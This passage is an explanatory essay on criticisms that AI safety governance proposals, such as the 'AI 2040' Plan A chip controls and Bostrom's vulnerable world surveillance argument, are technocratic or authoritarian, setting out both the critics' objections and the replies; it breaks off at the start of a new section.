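# Charges that AI safety governance is technocratic or authoritarian, and the replies

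## What the charge says and what its words mean

AI safety governance consists of laws, treaties, standards and company rules, many not yet put into practice, intended to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Safety advocates are the people and organisations that want binding limits on AI because they fear such a catastrophe. They worry most about existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since about 2019, critics on the left and among libertarians have replied that the limits would themselves be dangerous because they would give too few people too much power. These critics call the proposals technocratic or authoritarian, and often both.

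In July 2026 a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which recommends a course called Plan A. In the scenario the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text and runs the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (the forecasters expect to find 98.5 per cent) and move them into licensed data centres. Each side's auditors may inspect the other's data centres. Companies keep training models there under a ceiling on capability that rises at the same pace in both countries, until a pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. In a second post,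 *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander adds two details that drew much of the criticism. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them at any time, and after 2030 big companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit, and that the plan would give the state the tools for "deep repression and control". Others spoke of a "global panopticon". The forecasters answered Krier line by line in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. They wrote that regulators would ban only the plainly dangerous kinds of research, and that companies would have to publish their methods so that anyone could check the regulators' evidence. More companies and countries would be at the frontier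 than are now. They added that the American government can already look inside the data centres if it wants to, and that the president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry. Alexander compares the plan to the regulation of Xanax, whose makers register with the government and submit to inspections while life outside the factory goes on much as before. He concedes that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom.

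One reader of the forecasters' answer complained that it listed several disagreements as misrepresentations, such as whether it matters much to give more powers to a government that already has many. The complaint has force well beyond this exchange. People on both sides argue about what a proposal contains, what it would turn into and what its authors want as if these were the same question.

Critics attack other proposals too, and Plan A shares features with some of them. One is surveillance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that if technology ever lets small groups destroy civilisation, very close monitoring of everyone may be the only way to prevent it. Licensing would forbid firms to train or release a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, without an authority's approval. Treaty bodies would enforce limits between states. *An International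 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips and outlaw some research. A pause would halt work on more capable models for a time. Some legislators want to go further, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. The most drastic proposal, which is not part of Plan A, is the pivotal act, a decisive step by which one group with powerful AI stops everyone else from building dangerous AI.

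Krier has suggested that people's reactions to such ideas depend on which takeover they fear most: by AI, by companies, or by governments. This describes the debate fairly well. Safety advocates fear the AI. Left critics mostly fear the companies, and the experts around them who decide the public's future without consulting it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, writes in *A Roadmap for Action* that AI is "a fight about power, not progress", and that prophets of doom and of utopia alike treat everyone else as passive witnesses. Libertarian critics fear the state and its permits, inspectors and prisons. Some people fit neither group of critics neatly. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected to licensing on both grounds in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that a few companies would keep full use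 of the strongest models while everyone else got a restricted service, and that an "undemocratic licensing board" would have the final say over who may build them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who broadly favours limits on AI, thinks Krier's map omits the most important factor. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he argues that attitudes should depend on whether a person expects superintelligence at all. He quotes Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who says he would side with the plan's detractors if he were confident that AI is a normal technology, and would be closer to its authors if he were confident that superintelligence is coming by 2030. Buterin does not know which is true. Expectations about superintelligence surely explain much of the dispute, but not all of it. The investor Albert Wenger accepted in late 2023 that the downsides of technology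 now include existential risk, but still held, in *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward*, that safety through oversight needs "way too much government power", because the state would have to control first the models, then the chips, then the algorithms.

### Technocratic and authoritarian

In a technocracy, experts make the binding decisions instead of the people affected or their representatives. Expert advice, however influential, is not technocracy as long as someone answerable to the public can reject it.

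"Authoritarian" describes power that those subject to it cannot effectively contest, limit or remove. A right of appeal does little for a company if the appeal takes ten years and its data centre stands idle in the meantime. The word can describe a particular power as well as a whole regime, so a democracy can hold an authoritarian power, such as the power to issue secret orders that no court may review, without being a dictatorship.

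A government can be authoritarian without being technocratic. Hugo Chávez won the Venezuelan presidency in 1998. After a strike that ended in early 2003, he dismissed some 18,000 employees of the state oil company, including many engineers and managers. The next year his allies in the legislature added twelve seats to the Supreme Court and filled them. Hardly anyone would call this rule by experts, but the institutions that could have checked him lost the power to do so, even as voters kept re-electing him.

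The Bank of England, by contrast, is technocratic but not authoritarian. Since 1997 an unelected committee of nine, mostly economists, has set British interest rates. But the elected government sets the inflation target, and the governor must write a public letter of explanation when inflation misses it by more than a percentage point. The Treasury can overrule the committee in an emergency, and Parliament could abolish the arrangement with an ordinary Act.

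Scholars of AI mostly use "authoritarian" more narrowly than the critics do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) starts from "digital authoritarianism", a term for authoritarian regimes' use of information technology to watch, repress and manipulate people. It also finds that scattered AI systems can serve authoritarian ends, as centralised ones do, and that they escape oversight because they are scattered. It is therefore a mistake to treat central control as the mark of authoritarian power and dispersal as the cure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about catastrophic risk. It argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared AI is automatically safe, and that what matters is accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

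### Three claims that critics run together

The accusation against safety advocates contains a claim about ideology, a claim about the proposals and a claim about abuse. Each needs its own evidence, and a critic can be right about only one of them.

The claim about ideology is that the people behind the proposals distrust the public and are comfortable with control. Howard makes a version of it when he invokes "elite panic", the sociologists' term for elites' habit of assuming that ordinary people behave badly in disasters and need controlling. Evidence for the claim would come from what advocates write and do over time, especially when a milder measure would work as well as a harsh one. The record around Plan A is mixed. One of its authors, replying to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, admitted that the stereotype of safety people planning to concentrate power for the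 greater good has some basis, since various past proposals were like that. Under the AI Futures Project's own announcement, a commenter asked for security clearances and criminal penalties to stop AI researchers sharing what they learn, citing the secrecy that Washington has imposed on radar since the Second World War. An author replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would harm public understanding of the risks, but was open to it if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the damage. That reply will not reassure a civil libertarian, but it falls far short of contempt for the public. Even if the advocates' motives were bad, their proposals could still be sound.

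The claim about the proposals is that the powers they would create are authoritarian as they stand. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, grants that Plan A has "anti-authoritarian intent" but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and at odds with at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, the American protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. The plan's text settles some points. Krier likened the plan to central planning, but Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about it, note that it would create no single global regulator and that each country would regulate its own companies. The text leaves other points open, including whether the system would be accountable. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan has no procedure for a dispute between Washington and Beijing over what to forbid. In the scenario, the two presidents yell, bargain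 and threaten until they agree.

The claim about abuse is that the powers would end up in bad hands or serve bad purposes, whatever their creators intend. Supporting this forecast requires showing how the abuse could happen, what happened to similar powers, and what would probably happen if nobody created these ones. Ways the powers could be abused are easy to find. The same essay points out that Plan A would route almost all use of AI through data centres where a government could read it, and that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government might pass the ban on open-weight models but skip the duty to publish research. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists ways officials could misuse controls built into chips: to watch legitimate researchers, hold back a commercial rival, or deny computing power for political reasons.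 The comparison with a world without these powers is harder. Plan A's reply is that surveillance would be worse without the plan, since fewer companies and countries would control the strongest AI and the public would see less of what they did. If so, listing possible abuses is not enough to settle the question.

### Four questions to put to any power

It helps to ask the same four questions about a draft law and about a forecast of what the law will become: who decides, what the power covers, how the people under it can contest it, and when it ends. The first answer shows how technocratic the power is, and the other three show how authoritarian it is.

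Arguments about AI already depend on these points, though the people making them seldom say so. The libertarian magazine Reason objects to the scope of a ban on superintelligence now before the US Congress. Its article *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) contends that AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. Lawyers look at contestability. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how free-speech law, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment would expose a licensing scheme to challenge in American courts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cares about the end date. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency, and he writes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a pause of some years may be necessary, but he opposes a permanent ban.

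Three older powers show how the answers can vary. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before it can enter service. Formally, the agency's engineers decide, but in practice it has let manufacturers' employees sign off much of the work. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The power applies only to the aircraft, so anyone may study aerodynamics or publish a wing design. A manufacturer can challenge the agency's final orders in a federal appeals court, and Congress can change the rules, as it did for certification in 2020. The power has no end date, though Congress renews the agency's authority every few years. It is technocratic but hardly authoritarian, and its best-known failure came from too much deference to industry.

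The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors in the United States. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. People who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing and then go to court. A reactor's first licence runs for up to 40 years, and the commission may renew it. The Atomic Energy Act, which provides this fairly narrow power over reactors, also contains a very wide power over information. The government reads it as making information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen an official file.

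AI could fall on either side of that line. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from nuclear governance because training a frontier model today takes scarce, expensive hardware that inspectors can find and count. If a much more efficient algorithm let people train dangerous models on modest hardware, inspectors would have to look in far more places, or governments would have to control the algorithm itself.

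Wartime censorship fares worst on the first three questions and best on the last. In December 1941 President Roosevelt set up an Office of Censorship under Byron Price, an Associated Press news editor, and gave him "absolute discretion" over mail, cables and radio messages crossing the American border. Price's staff, more than 14,000 at its peak, opened private letters, and a correspondent who objected had almost no recourse. Newspapers and broadcasters inside the country followed a voluntary code. Congress had granted the power only for the war, and Price stopped the censoring in August 1945, within a day or so of Japan's surrender. By contrast, the government's power to keep inventions secret, which Congress granted for two years in 1940 and then extended for the length of the war, became permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951.

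## Global surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Critics who say that safety advocates want to watch everyone usually have Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Global Policy, 2019) in mind. In it, Bostrom imagined a world where everybody wears a camera around the neck so that the police can stop a mass killer in time. Most of his examples come from nuclear weapons, germs and the climate, and AI appears mainly as the software that analyzes the video. But few people have argued for universal surveillance so openly, and critics often cite the paper to show that fear of catastrophe leads to a police state.

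### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Balls cannot be returned to the urn, because technologies cannot be un-invented.

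Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Nobody knew this in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and he considers how the American government might have responded. If it banned nuclear physics, students would wonder why, some would work out the answer, and scientists abroad would find it on their own. If it confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, while the police raid homes and may execute people on the spot for having banned materials.

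Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but far short of extinction.

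The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for the way the world works now. It has three features:

- States cannot police well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

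He then sorts the ways a world like this could come to grief.

| Type | How the damage happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance to bring in reluctant states |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, stand to gain from a hugely destructive act | "Safe first strike": nuclear forces that a surprise attack could wipe out | Global governance |
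| 2b | Very many people each gain from an act that does slight damage | "Worse global warming": a far more sensitive climate | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement at home |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that its users miss | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if everyone shares it |

Physicists have made the kind of mistake that could lead to the hidden danger, even though it sounds the most far-fetched. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the yield. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that their mistake was about lithium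 and not the atmosphere.

### Four ways to make a vulnerable world safe

Bostrom considers four remedies: restrict the development of technology, change people's motives, police so well that almost no attempt succeeds, or build global governance strong enough to bind states. He expects little from the first two. Stopping invention everywhere would sacrifice so much that he considers it an existential catastrophe in its own right. But he favours slowing particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective ones. If the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, however, this only delays the danger.

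Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk from easy mass destruction. Even halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to bring down civilisation with a new technology. It might be one, a thousand or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual therefore helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10 per cent of a range spanning three orders and 5 per cent of a range spanning six.

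This leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a guard could look into any cell at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings and passes suspicious feeds to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own.

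Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output, and that savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it. His arithmetic is roughly right, since the total in 2019 would have been about $1.1 trillion, or some 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and a little under 1 per cent after adjusting for local prices. Bostrom uses the $140 figure to illustrate how cheap the technology might become, and does not add up what the equipment, the officers and the police would cost.

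### Why stopping 99 per cent of attempts may not be enough

The reasoning that leads from the urn to the freedom tag concerns only type 1, where destruction becomes easy. It has six premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point put mass destruction within reach of very many people.
2. Among so many people, a few will use it whatever the penalty.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and protective technology will fail or come too late.
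4. The police can stop nearly every attempt only by watching nearly everyone, nearly all the time, in every country.
5. Such a system takes years to build, and the warning may be a matter of days or hours.
6. The catastrophe that the system would prevent is worse than the harm that it would do.

If all six are true, governments should build the system before the dangerous technology appears.

An example shows why the policing has to be so good. Suppose a million people could cause a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that a particular person does not try is 0.999999. The chance that none of them tries is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 0.37, so the chance of at least one attempt is about 63 per cent a year.

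Suppose the police stop 99 per cent of attempts. The chance that one succeeds falls to about 1 per cent a year, but over a century it builds up to about 63 per cent again. To hold the risk for the century to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. In general, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e^(−N·p·m·T), where N is the number of people able to try, p the yearly chance that each one does, m the share of attempts that the police miss, and T the number of years.

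The result depends on the assumed numbers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, but this is a share of people, not a yearly rate. If one person in a million would make an attempt once in fifty years, a million capable people would produce about one attempt in that time, and police who stopped 99 per cent of attempts would hold the risk of a success over a century to about 2 per cent. If all eight billion people could use the technology, some 8,000 would do so, making about 160 attempts a year, and the same police would miss one or two of them. The example also assumes that a single success is a disaster for everyone. That might be true of a new germ, but with easy nukes each success would destroy one city, and devastating civilisation would take hundreds of successes.

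Near-perfect interception would also harm innocent people, because the police must act on weak signs. A biologist making a vaccine and a biologist making a weapon may take many of the same steps. Bostrom mentions that governments without full monitoring might try extreme measures, such as locking up anyone whom unreliable indicators give more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, up to 99 in every 100 prisoners would be innocent. He predicts that the public would support such a policy after a few major cities had been destroyed, and he is probably right.

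### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom does not assert all six premises. He calls it "an open question" whether the urn holds a black ball, though he adds that nobody should be at all confident that it does not. He also declines to weigh the harm of surveillance against the harm of catastrophe: "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments." Without that comparison, the argument gives only what he calls a pro tanto reason to build up surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He thinks the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

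Bostrom also describes the dangers. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress". He warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He explains in a note that he gave the "freedom tag" its Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses people could find for it.

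Critics have often dropped these conditions. In *Existential security* (2023), the security scholars Hobson and Corry describe Bostrom as advocating extensive exceptional measures, an interpretation they take from the critics Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, made a similar mistake in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). He quotes Bostrom as holding that it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance. Tabarrok presents this as Bostrom's answer to black balls in general, but Bostrom was discussing an imagined germ that would kill billions if one person released it. When a reader called Zach objected in the comments, Tabarrok agreed that he had been a little sloppy.

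Tabarrok still held to his main point, and he had some evidence for it. In a box of policy implications at the start of the paper, Bostrom writes that, to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that democratise mass destruction, civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention appears. He ends the paper by advising anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. His 2021 Aeon essay with Matthew van der Merwe, which reached a wider public, ends with nearly the same advice. Some critics add that he made turnkey totalitarianism the centrepiece of a TED talk and of an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who worry about existential risk, had anticipated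 the problem. In a thread on the draft, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one of them suggested making the panopticon passage drier and more boring.

Bostrom's argument about timing also weakens the defence that his proposal is only conditional. He doubts that governments can wait until a black ball is in sight, because a blogger might explain the dangerous trick to the world the day after a laboratory publishes its result. He therefore raises the possibility of building the capacity for intrusive surveillance early and leaving most of it unused. Governments that did this would build the system without knowing whether the danger exists. Bostrom adds that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

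Bostrom recommends that people look more favourably on surveillance than they otherwise would, but he does not recommend the panopticon. For the present he suggests partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, stricter rules on who may buy biotechnology supplies, and having a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA for everyone else. Hobson and Corry have a stronger case when they treat the paper as a sign of where this kind of thinking can lead. The economist Robin Hanson, a friendlier reader, complained in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that Bostrom looked for new advantages of stronger governance without looking as hard for new disadvantages. Bostrom admits this, writing that he will say almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known.

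### Objections and replies

Bostrom's urn suggests that nobody can tell what an invention will do until it is out. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks this is too crude. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply for the same journal, he argues that new technologies grow out of existing ones through testing and refinement, so researchers could map the branches in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. He would build the map with expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models. Bostrom partly agrees, allowing that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour. But the map would probably have gaps around the most dangerous inventions. As Tabarrok points out, if nuclear war kills billions, quantum mechanics will have turned out to be a black ball, and nobody foresaw that when physicists were developing it. An accurate map would also help people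 who want to use dangerous inventions.

Hanson doubts that the urn is getting more dangerous. He had heard many people in technology warn that small groups can do ever more damage, but had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb are about equally lethal per dollar, while the heavier weapons need large teams. This is decent evidence against a black ball in the near future. It is weaker evidence against one "at some point", but a hypothesis without a date is hard to refute and does little to help governments decide when to act. Sandberg and Hanson were also writing in 2018, before general-purpose AI could give a novice something like expert help, and such help might change the pattern.

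Bostrom infers from the variety of human character that some people would want to devastate the world. He lists hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives, but he has no measure of how many people would act on them. Few people in history seem to have both wanted to kill millions and come close to doing it. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, scientists and thousands of members that sought nuclear and biological weapons. Its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, causing no known injuries, and killed thirteen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many terrorists want something that a ruined world could not give them, so governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. Bostrom's defenders can answer that Aum failed for lack of ability, and that the hypothesis concerns a world where ability is no longer scarce. The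 historical record cannot settle this, because attempts could be rare either because few people want to kill millions or because it is hard to do.

Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual is not fixed in size. He thinks totalitarian rule helps to produce such people, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death. Creeping surveillance could therefore produce more of the people it is meant to catch. The idea is plausible, though a novel is thin evidence for it. Bostrom's arithmetic about halving the residual also implies that, on his assumptions, doubling it would raise the risk only modestly.

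Tabarrok's most original argument is that technology can also protect people. One invention can make another harmless, and cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems would limit an artificial plague without any surveillance. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, he reasons, humanity is safer drawing faster, with more people drawing. In an urn of ten balls that includes one black ball and its antidote, drawing one ball at a time gives an even chance that the antidote comes first. Drawing five at a time gives a four-in-nine chance that the two come out together, and about a 72 per cent chance that the antidote comes out no later than the black ball.

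Another commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that discovering a defence is not the same as deploying it. A killer needs to release a germ only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that by an antidote he means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when both appear together, which makes his argument true by definition. Zach's defence of Bostrom also relies on a definition, because if a black ball is a technology that devastates civilisation by default, masks and vaccines are already assumed to have failed. The remaining question is whether any invention exists that no affordable defence can match in time, and neither side has much evidence. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, since eighty years of work have produced no reliable shield against a large attack. A similar disagreement divides people who would restrict AI models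 from people who would rather strengthen society's defences.

Tabarrok also doubts that governments can slow the right technologies. He expects that if the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, would obey but North Korea would not, so the ban would hold back peaceful uses more than military ones. He makes an exception for narrow agreements and monitoring like those that have restrained nuclear weapons, and his view of such limited measures is close to Bostrom's.

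Tabarrok argues that even if surveillance worked as a defence, the state running it could be worse than the danger. A government that must watch everyone for centuries has to stay in power for centuries, so it would have reason to crush dissent, blame scapegoats and suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. It might also stop caring about catastrophe. Many governments subsidise farming in ways that damage the environment because a small, organised group benefits, and Tabarrok sees no reason why a world government would be better at resisting such groups.

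Bostrom suggests that designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and could show each official only the information the task requires. He argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a crueller one from being built in a panic. He is also willing to accept some added risk of totalitarianism if the protection is worth it. A commenter arguing against Tabarrok said that strong surveillance might be necessary only during a dangerous period and only for certain activities. Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back, and nobody has shown him one. Bostrom quotes a similar worry from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be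 available to the first government that wanted to misuse them.

Bostrom's panopticon would be authoritarian in the ordinary sense, even as he describes it. Officers would decide whom to question or arrest, supervised by other officials and software. Bostrom wants the system to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but it would monitor everything. He describes no way for people wearing the tags to appeal. If nobody ever found a defence against the dangerous technology, the officers' power would be permanent. The system would do some harm even without a tyrant, and Bostrom concedes that people who know they are being recorded might become "more guarded and blandly conventional".

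Whether universal surveillance is worth its risks depends on how bad each outcome is, and Bostrom's own definitions count against it. He set the threshold for devastation below extinction, at a level from which humanity might recover. A permanent global tyranny could be an existential catastrophe in his sense, because it could ruin humanity's prospects for good. If surveillance cut the chance of devastation by 20 percentage points and raised the chance of permanent tyranny by 5, it would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than four times as bad as the devastation. People who care a great deal about the distant future, as Bostrom does, may well think it far worse. Hanson warns against relying much on such comparisons in either direction, because he suspects that weighing one unlikely extreme against another makes bad policy.

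### Where AI fits

One way AI could become a black ball is by giving many people the ability to make something like a new plague. That would be a type 1 danger, and the six premises would apply to it, although governments could try to control AI systems and laboratory supplies before resorting to surveillance.

Most safety advocates, however, worry at least as much that a company or a state will build a superintelligence that it cannot control. Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence as a real-world version of type 2a, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone more reckless. He sees no clear way for domestic surveillance to reduce type 2a dangers and thinks it is just as likely to make them worse, since governments with strong control at home have fought the bloodiest wars.

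Plan A's inspectors would monitor chips and data centres, so critics who call it a "global panopticon" are comparing it to a far more sweeping scheme. Their case would be stronger if dangerous models stopped needing scarce hardware, because inspectors might then have to monitor homes.

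## Expert rule and democratic consent

Many critics on the left would object to safety proposals even if the measures worked and nobody abused them, because a small circle of specialists drew them up without asking the public. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices that bind everyone need the consent of the people they affect.
2. A small group, whose members have similar backgrounds and the same few funders, decided which dangers to humanity matter most and what to do about them.
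3. The group's proposals therefore lack authority, even if its members mean well.

### The techno-utopian approach

The fullest version of the argument came from inside the field, in *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They later revised the paper as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

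They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they regard as the founding and still the most influential way of thinking about existential risk. It combines three beliefs: that there is value in people becoming something more than human (transhumanism), that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, however many people share it (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now (strong longtermism). Under Bostrom's early definition, never reaching "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe, so humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology and still have suffered one.

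Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, and they are probably right, but their evidence is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 transhumanists, 90 per cent of whom were men. Neither survey sampled the general public, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked.

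Their more important claim is that calculations about risk include moral choices. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the policy saves 8,000 lives on average. If the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future also count (a low estimate from the literature that Cremer and Kemp cite), it saves ten billion. If the policy also killed a million people, it would do far more harm than good by the first count and far more good than harm by the second, although the estimate of the risk is the same in both. Whoever did the calculation chose whom to count, and a reader who sees only the total may not notice that choice.

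This objection is strong against policies that rest on tiny probabilities but much weaker against the present case for limits on AI. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If he is right, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is more than 800 million, and caring about that requires no theory about the far future.

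Critics also question where the 10 per cent comes from. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the Berlin research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, point out that such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can test. Published estimates vary. Cremer and Kemp cite one in six for an existential catastrophe this century and one in two for collapse or extinction by 2100, though these are estimates of different events. Beard (2020), who reviewed the methods behind such figures, found that people in the field still often relied on badly made estimates when better ones existed. But a government that does nothing also relies on a judgement that the chance is small, and that judgement has no better statistics behind it.

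Cremer and Kemp also worry about "response risk", the harm that a remedy may do. Governments have often used fear to gather power, and human extinction is perhaps the greatest fear they could use. Their best example is the atomic bomb, which led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch a nuclear war. They also cite a study in which deaths from natural disasters were higher where the executive had more emergency powers, after controlling for the size of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments that seek such powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

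Their treatment of Bostrom drew the sharpest replies. They wrote that his vulnerable world paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance", and kept the phrase in the 2024 version. Bostrom's defenders protested that his argument was conditional. One answer was that his intention matters less than what an official would take away from the paper. Another critic proposed that an author can write speculative philosophy, or can advise governments with the caution that this demands, but should not claim a philosopher's freedom to speculate along with an adviser's influence. That rule is fair, but it does not excuse misdescribing what Bostrom wrote.

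*Democratising Risk*, a 2021 paper by Cremer and Kemp, argues that people who feared dangerous technology hardly ever proposed stopping it. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommended research on making it safe instead of a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp saw no reason why steering many technologies at once should be easier than "outright bans and moratoriums". Safety advocates now ask for pauses, caps and bans, and other critics call those authoritarian. Libertarians would find little support in Cremer and Kemp, who wanted more control over technology, provided the public exercised it.

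### A small field with few funders

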